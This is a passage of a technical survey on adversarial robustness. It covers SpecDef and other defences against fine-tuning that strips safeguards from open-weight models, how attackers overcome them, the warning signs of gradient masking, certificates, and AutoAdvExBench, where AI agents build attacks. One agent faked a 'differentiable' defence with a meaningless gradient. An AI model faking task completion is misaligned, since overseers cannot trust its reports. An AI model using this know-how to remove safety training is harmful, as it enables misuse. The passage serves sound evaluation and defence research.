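Their defence, SpecDef (spectral deformation), enlarges some singular values in selected layers and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. Suppose a model multiplies its input by ab, with a = b = 1, and someone wants to retrain it to multiply by 2. With a squared-error loss and an input of 1, the largest curvature is 1. If the defender changes the weights to a = 100 and b = 0.01, the model gives the same outputs but the largest curvature is 10,000. One training step at a learning rate of 0.1 now takes the product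 from 1 to about 1,001.

High curvature also comes with large gradients, so it does not always slow training. Rosati and colleagues found that a weak version of SpecDef could speed up training. The defence relies on making the curvature so high that any stable learning rate is too small to change the weights meaningfully in ordinary computer arithmetic.

SpecDef changed benchmark scores by about one point at most. When strong enough, it made fine-tuning of an eight-billion-parameter language model diverge at every learning rate tested. On an image generator trained not to produce nudity, retraining raised the number of nudity detections from 59 to 311 without further protection and to 128 with an earlier defence. With SpecDef the number fell to zero, probably because retraining had broken the model, which the study counts as a success for the defence. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning,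 one of the main reasons to publish weights.

### Optimizers that use curvature

Dividing each part of the gradient by its own curvature would solve the two-weight example in one step. Second-order optimizers use this idea, though in practice they only estimate the curvature. Rosati and colleagues tested three curvature-aware optimizers on language models protected by six earlier defences. At one setting, several of them had resisted Adam, a standard first-order optimizer. One curvature-aware optimizer overcame all six defences, and another overcame five. The third did much worse, but it was also slow on the undefended model.

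But curvature information may not have been essential. All the earlier defences also failed against Adam once the researchers varied its learning rate, and in most cases Adam then needed about as few steps as the attack that used curvature. As with logit pairing, the original test had depended too much on the attack's step size.

The earlier defences did not have unusually large singular values. Rosati and colleagues think these defences instead created flat regions in the loss for the harmful task. Several runs did settle where the gradient was small and the loss stopped changing. Larger batches, which reduce random noise in the gradient, made little difference to most of the defences, so noise is a less likely explanation.

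SpecDef resisted all three curvature-aware optimizers when it was strong enough. Its sharpest curvature is mostly in the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, which describe how pairs of weights interact. Many practical methods ignore these entries. Newton's method uses the full Hessian, but it slows down when the Hessian changes quickly, and SpecDef often makes it change faster. In a small classification problem, the best second-order method's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 61.6%, even after its settings were retuned for the altered network.

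### The limit on this kind of defence

Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it. Under common assumptions about the data and the activation functions, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. If their largest singular value is M, an attacker can reduce it to M^{1/k} by rewriting the model as an equivalent one about k times larger. Reducing a value of one million to 100 takes k = 3, and reducing one trillion to 100 takes k = 6. If the defender squares M, the attacker therefore only needs to make the rewritten model about twice as large.

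The proof applies to defences that work by raising the largest curvature. According to the study's analysis, the earlier defences work differently, so the evidence against them is experimental.

### Slower attacks and the cost of success

The earlier language model defences are the closest parallel to masked input gradients. They seem to have flattened the loss that the attacker optimizes, and they looked strong until someone changed the optimizer or its settings. SpecDef is less similar. Its gradients are accurate and often very large, but no practical step size works.

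The two problems also differ in what counts as success for the defender. A classifier does not become more robust when adversarial examples take longer to find, because the examples still exist. With open weights, harmful versions of the model also exist, because an attacker with enough data and computing power could train one from scratch. The defender wants to increase the data and computing power needed to reach one, so slowing the attack can count as success.

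Rosati and colleagues therefore distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, from security against a determined attacker. Slower training could prevent someone from removing safeguards by accident and could deter attackers with little skill or money, but it would not stop a well-funded attacker. On a model with 360 million parameters, undoing the strongest version of SpecDef took about ten times as many parameters and raised the average time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The attacker also has to retrain the model only once, because anyone can copy the resulting weights.

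## How masked gradients are detected and how attacks are built

In most of the cases so far, someone had to design or adjust an attack to find the weakness. Several checks can show that an attack is failing before anyone knows why.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should not occur when a gradient attack works properly:

| Warning sign | Why a working attack would not produce it |
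|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | Many steps can reach anything one step can, so the iterative attack has probably stopped on a low peak of the loss |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and also has the gradients |
| Accuracy stays above zero at an unlimited radius | The attacker can replace the image with one from another class |
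| Random search finds adversarial examples that gradients miss | Trying 100,000 or so random points is a much weaker search than following a useful gradient |
| A larger radius does not lower accuracy | A larger radius allows every change that a smaller one does, and more |

An adversarial example proves a weakness however the attacker found it, so if one FGSM step, a black-box attack or random search breaks an input that PGD could not, the model's accuracy measured with PGD is too high. Accuracy measured under an attack also overestimates robustness if it stays above zero at an unlimited radius or rises with the radius, even if no other attack has found an adversarial example. For example, one network that Gomes trained on FGSM examples at 16/255 classified 71% of unaltered images correctly, 77% after an FGSM attack at 8/255 and 88.5% after one at 16/255.

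Accuracy that stays level as the radius grows suggests masked gradients but doesn't prove them, because the model may be robust over that range. For example, the ballot reader trained on clear bubbles kept almost 100% accuracy from 4/255 to 16/255 even under the better loss.

The conclusive signs prove that the attack missed adversarial examples, but not that the gradients are masked. An attack can also miss them because it takes too few steps or has a coding mistake like the one in SABRE's evaluation. For example, an "unlimited" attack that takes 20 steps of 2/255 can change a pixel value by at most 40/255, so the model may keep some accuracy because the attack cannot go far enough.

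A two-point gap between a black-box attack and a gradient-based one is weak evidence of masking, because small gaps are also common on models that don't mask gradients. In Croce and Hein's tests, the black-box Square Attack was the strongest part of AutoAttack, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks. On one of the nine, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while the two versions of PGD reduced it to 90.57%.

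On CIFAR-10, whether Square Attack beats PGD depends on the version of PGD. Square Attack beat the cross-entropy version on 7 of 28 networks, but it beat the targeted DLR version on only one, the k-winners-take-all network. On the other six, the logit gradients were still useful, and a better loss or a target class was more necessary than a black-box attack.

### Masked models that pass the checks

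Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case of masking, and Gomes's measurements on CIFAR-10 confirm this. The table gives accuracy at a radius of 8/255, except in the column for PGD without a limit on the radius. Gradient clipping here means limiting the size of weight updates during otherwise ordinary training.

| Network | FGSM | PGD | PGD, no limit | SPSA (black-box) | AutoAttack |
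|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD training | 35.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| FGSM training, collapsed | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| Feature scattering | 71.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% |

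PGD beat FGSM on every masked network, so the first warning sign never appeared. The feature scattering network's accuracy also fell to zero at an unlimited radius, and the black-box attack lowered it by only half a point more than PGD did. Yet AutoAttack lowered it by another 28 points. Of the last four networks, only the adversarial interpolation network clearly failed one of these checks, with 4% accuracy left at an unlimited radius.

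Gomes proposed another sign of masked gradients, a large drop in accuracy between FGSM and a stronger attack. All four of these networks show such a drop, but so does the undefended one, whose accuracy fell from 43% to zero. A large drop shows that single-step attacks such as FGSM are unreliable on that model, but it does not show that PGD is unreliable too.

Gomes also tried to measure masking without running a strong attack. One of the two most successful measures was the cosine of the angle between the changes that FGSM and ten-step PGD make to the same image. If the first gradient is a good guide, the two changes point in similar directions. At 8/255, the average cosine was between 0.65 and 0.77 for nine published defences that showed no signs of masking, and CURE had the highest. It was 0.48 for feature scattering, 0.45 for adversarial interpolation and 0.07 for the collapsed network.

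But the undefended ResNet-18 scored 0.06, about the same as the collapsed network. The measure can therefore separate masked networks from robust ones, but not from undefended ones. Gomes notes that the values also depend on the architecture, so a tester first needs a robust network of the same type for comparison. The method also assumes that PGD finds a good direction. If both attacks follow the same misleading gradient, their agreement is uninformative. The first-order stationary condition, which the section on TRADES describes, is similarly uninformative where the gradient is zero.

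### CLEVER, a score without an attack

A score that does not depend on any attack might avoid these problems. CLEVER (Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) estimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example from the steepness of the logits. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, set out the reasoning behind it. Let g(x) = z_c(x) − z_t(x) be the lead of the predicted class c over another class t. If the gradient of g is never longer than L within a distance R of the original input x₀, the lead can shrink by at most L per unit of distance. The model therefore cannot switch to class t within a distance of

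$$\epsilon = \min\left(\frac{g(x_0)}{L},\; R\right)$$

With a lead of 2 and L = 4, for example, the nearest such error is at least 0.5 away. This is guaranteed if L is the true maximum, but CLEVER only estimates L. It computes the size of the gradient at many random points around the input, such as 100 batches of 200, and keeps the largest value from each batch. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate how large the gradient could get.

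Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed how to defeat the score with a staircase. Take an undefended network and round each pixel value up to the next of 255 levels before the network receives it:

$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil 255x \rceil}{255}$$

Passing the input through a staircase function hardly changes the image, and the network remains about as easy to fool as before. But the staircase is flat everywhere except at the jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero. CLEVER then treats the model as constant and gives it the highest possible robustness score.

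CLEVER's theory excludes functions that jump, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp. The resulting function meets the theory's conditions and has an enormous L, but the sampling rarely detects it. Suppose the ramp takes up a billionth of each step. A random CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the probability that at least one lands on a ramp is about three in a million. Even 20,000 samples would have only a 6% chance of including a nonzero gradient.

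If too few steep points are sampled, L is too small and the estimated safe distance is too large. CLEVER then overestimates robustness, as a failed attack does, and Goodfellow added that it does so without warning. A high score could mean either that the model is robust or that its gradients are masked.

Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER is for people who know how their own network works, and who could therefore apply BPDA to the staircase and sample the gradients of the network behind it. The score also uses logits, so a saturated softmax does not affect it. They tested the approach on an ImageNet classifier with two input transformations that mask gradients, and the transformations no longer made the model look more robust. With the runner-up class as the target, the average score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with pixel values reduced to three bits and 0.115 with JPEG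 compression.

This solves the problem in the staircase example, but the user has to find the component that hides the gradient and choose a suitable replacement. An adaptive attack requires the same knowledge, so CLEVER loses much of its advantage over attacks. CLEVER should do better on rugged surfaces with very large gradients, such as those of the front-end models from 2024. Large gradients raise L and lower the score, so the error would be to underestimate robustness.

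Weng and colleagues also proposed a second-order score. It uses the formula for the lower bound in CURE's theorem, but replaces the curvature at the original input with the largest curvature within distance R of that input. They again estimated the maximum by sampling, so this score can also miss a sharp bend in a small region.

### Certificates from curvature bounds

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, proved limits on the curvature instead of relying on sampling. These limits hold at every input and depend only on the network's weights.

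This is easiest to see for a network with two layers. Let W₁ be the first layer's weight matrix, u(x) its outputs before the activation function σ, and v the difference between the last layer's weights for the correct class y and a wrong class t. The Hessian of the lead f = z_y − z_t is:

$$\nabla^2 f(x) = W_1^\top\,\mathrm{diag}\left(v \odot \sigma''(u(x))\right) W_1$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Only σ″ depends on the input, and for softplus it lies between 0 and ¼. Substituting its highest and lowest possible values for each unit gives an upper limit M and a lower limit m on all the eigenvalues for any image. For deeper networks, Singla and Feizi multiply together the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch a vector, which gives a valid but much looser limit.

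The limits make it possible to bound the distance to the decision boundary, where f = 0. Finding the nearest boundary point directly is hard because the search can get stuck. Singla and Feizi instead solve a related problem:

$$\max_{-1/M \,\le\, \eta \,\le\, -1/m}\; \min_x \left[\tfrac{1}{2}\|x-x_0\|^2 + \eta f(x)\right]$$

At any boundary point, the second term is zero and the expression equals half the squared distance from x₀. The minimum over all x therefore cannot exceed half the squared distance to the nearest boundary point, so every η gives a lower bound on that distance, and the outer maximum gives the tightest one. Within the allowed range of η, the inner function's Hessian, I + η∇²f, has no negative eigenvalues, so the function is convex and gradient descent cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not global. If the solution lies on the boundary, it is provably the nearest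 adversarial example for that pair of classes. The solution lay on the boundary for 44% of MNIST images with a two-layer network trained for low curvature, and for 20% with four layers.

Masking cannot falsely inflate such a certificate because the curvature limits m and M do not depend on sampled gradients. If a network is flat near an image and steep further out, its second derivative must be large somewhere in between, which widens the limits and shrinks the certified distance. Rescaling the logits doesn't help a defender either. Multiplying them by ten makes f, m and M ten times larger and the range of η ten times narrower, so ηf and the certificate stay the same.

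The method works best if training also penalizes the curvature bound. These are the shares of correctly classified MNIST images that Singla and Feizi certified, for fully connected networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer:

| Layers | Ordinary training, radius 0.5 | Curvature penalty, 0.5 | Penalty and adversarial training, 0.5 | Penalty and adversarial training, 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.17% | 83.53% | 95.59% | 69.79% |
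| 3 | 0.00% | 88.33% | 94.99% | 57.78% |
| 4 | 0.00% | 89.61% | 93.41% | 53.19% |

At the larger radius, competing methods that track the range of each unit's possible values certified at most 45%. A certificate may be too cautious, and with three or four layers the curvature limits were too loose to prove anything at this radius, so the zeros do not mean that the ordinary networks are easy to fool.

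Both radii are ℓ2 distances. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, so a certificate of 1.58 guarantees safety if each value changes by up to about 0.056, whereas tests of ℓ∞ robustness on MNIST usually allow changes of up to 0.3. By default, Singla and Feizi also computed each certificate only against the runner-up class, but a complete guarantee needs the smallest certificate across all nine wrong classes.

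Each certificate takes at most 600 gradient steps, 20 for each of up to 30 values of η. Covering all nine classes would take up to 5,400 steps, about three times as many as AutoAttack's white-box attacks use. Computing time is therefore less of an obstacle than the restriction to small networks with smooth activation functions. Singla and Feizi left CIFAR-10 out of their main comparison because shallow, fully connected networks perform poorly on it. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, works for much larger networks, but its guarantee holds only with high probability.

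### How often published figures were wrong

Most defended networks are too large to certify, so stronger attacks remain the main test. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack results give the best indication of how far published robust accuracies can be off. Of the 49 models without random components, 13 scored more than 10 percentage points below their published figures, and 8 of those scored more than 30 points below. One MNIST network fell from a claimed 64.25% to zero. Most of the other 36 published figures were slightly too high.

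No single attack would have been enough to find this. The table gives the number of models on which each attack beat the published evaluation, and the most by which it trailed the best of the four attacks on any one model:

| Attack | Beat the published figure | Largest gap to the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| PGD, targeted DLR | 45 of 49 | 12 points |
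| FAB | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on models with random components. Accuracy fell below the published figure in all nine, and by more than 10 points in seven.

These models are not a random sample, because Croce and Hein could only test defences whose creators had released models or code or supplied them on request, and several never replied. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness, as it did for the front-end models from 2024, so the true number of badly wrong claims may be larger than 13.

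### Building an attack on a new defence

The 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues documents how experienced attackers work when standard tests are not enough. For each of thirteen defences, they read the paper and source code and wrote down why the original evaluation might have missed something. They then built a loss to test that hypothesis, chose a way to optimize it, ran the attack and used the result to form the next hypothesis. They also reported failed attempts, which earlier attack papers had usually left out.

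Six principles recurred, and no single one would have been enough for all thirteen defences:

| Principle | Defences it applied to |
|---|---|
| Attack the whole defence, or something very close to it | 7 |
| Find the parts that matter and target them | 6 |
| Change the objective to make the attack easier | 6 |
| Use a loss whose high values mean success | 5 |
| Try different ways to optimize the loss | 5 |
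| Use a strong attack if the defence includes adversarial training | 3 |

The first two principles are compatible because they apply to different parts of building an attack. The attack should include everything the defence does to the image, especially any preprocessing, because an adversarial example made for the classifier alone may stop working once the image is processed. The attacker can then often concentrate on one or two components. For example, if a defence combines several models and checks that all rely on the same internal features, changing those features is enough to defeat it.

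Choosing the loss takes more care. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. Cross-entropy is not fully consistent, because the model may still be right on the input with the highest loss (see the section on CURE and local linearity regularization).

The problem is worse when a defence also has a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. Suppose a is positive when the classifier is wrong and b is positive when the detector accepts the input. An attacker who maximizes a + b will prefer a = 10 and b = −4, which the detector catches, to a = 1 and b = 1, which succeeds. Maximizing min(a, b) avoids this, because the minimum is positive only when the classifier is wrong and the detector accepts the input.

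An attacker can also copy the internal features of an unaltered image, which Tramèr and colleagues found effective against many detectors. The attacker picks an unaltered image from another class and changes the input until its activations at some inner layer match that image's. Later layers then respond as they would to the unaltered image, so the network gives the wrong label and a detector that uses those features finds nothing unusual.

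A consistent loss is useful only if the attacker can optimize it. Sometimes more steps, restarts or a black-box method are enough. For k-winners-take-all, the attack estimated the slope from many nearby points. An attacker can also use a surrogate, a similar model with useful gradients, to choose the direction of each step, then test the result on the real defence. The attack on the front-end models used the bare backbone as its surrogate. A surrogate can be quite inaccurate as long as changes that raise its loss usually raise the real model's loss too.

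Even networks without a defence can need repairs of this kind. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found three faults that inflated the measured robustness of ordinary networks:

- The cross-entropy loss is so close to zero that its gradient is unreliable. Aiming at the second most likely class usually fixes this.
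- The attack's own changes switch units on or off, so the gradient at the original image describes a different set of active units. At 8/255, one FGSM step switched 8% of the ReLU units in a small network and 21% of its max-pooling units, which pass on only the largest of several values. Smooth replacements on the backward pass help, as in BPDA.
- The attack stops too early. More steps solve this, and starting along a direction of high curvature can reduce the number needed.

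The first two repairs cut a small CIFAR-10 network's accuracy at 4/255 from 28.66% to 6.89% under FGSM and from 6.26% to 0.07% under PGD. The third fault can lead researchers to credit a training method with robustness it does not provide. A network trained with excessive weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept 7.11% accuracy after five PGD steps, compared with 0.12% for one trained without it, but this advantage disappeared after 100 steps.

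Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with ordinary gradient steps on a suitable loss and adding complexity only when that fails. A simple attack is easier to debug because each part can cause only a few kinds of failure. Their final attacks were all simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers and used only known techniques. They sent their results to the creators of all thirteen defences. Twelve teams accepted that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth did not respond.

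### Giving the work to AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each one needs tuning to its defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI agents could build such attacks. An agent receives a defence's code, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images that fool the model. It succeeds if the model's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

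The benchmark contains 75 defences. Twenty-four come from a Google self-study course in which published defences are rewritten as clean, short exercises. The other 51 are real research code. To find them, the team searched about 612,000 preprints, identified 211 suitable papers with public code, and got the defences from 46 of those papers to run.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues built an agent that works in four steps, each of which checks something the next one needs:

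1. Run the defence on an image and get class probabilities back.
2. Make that computation differentiable.
3. Take one FGSM step to see whether the gradient is useful.
4. Extend the step into a full PGD attack.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed the first step for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Many early failures came from messy code. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow. In one case, an agent made a defence "differentiable" by writing a gradient that just returned the sum of the pixel values. When the gradients existed but were misleading, the agent never found the right fix. It could therefore run a standard attack on unfamiliar code, but could not adapt the attack to the defence.

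Results improved within a few months. The first two rows of the table come from the version of March 2025, and the last two from the version of *AutoAdvExBench* at the ICML conference later that year:

| Agent | Exercise-style defences | Real defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

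Performance on the exercises did not reliably predict performance on research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly matched Opus 4 on the exercises but broke fewer than half as many real defences.

Even a perfect attacker might not reach 100%, because some defences work. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network keeps 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, just over half of its 87.14% on unaltered images, so AutoAttack's result would not count as a success here. The 37% figure also dates from 2025, and stronger models have appeared since. Contrary to Tramèr and colleagues, *Claudini* (2026), a study of attacks on language models, argues that automated attack search should become the minimum standard for testing defences.
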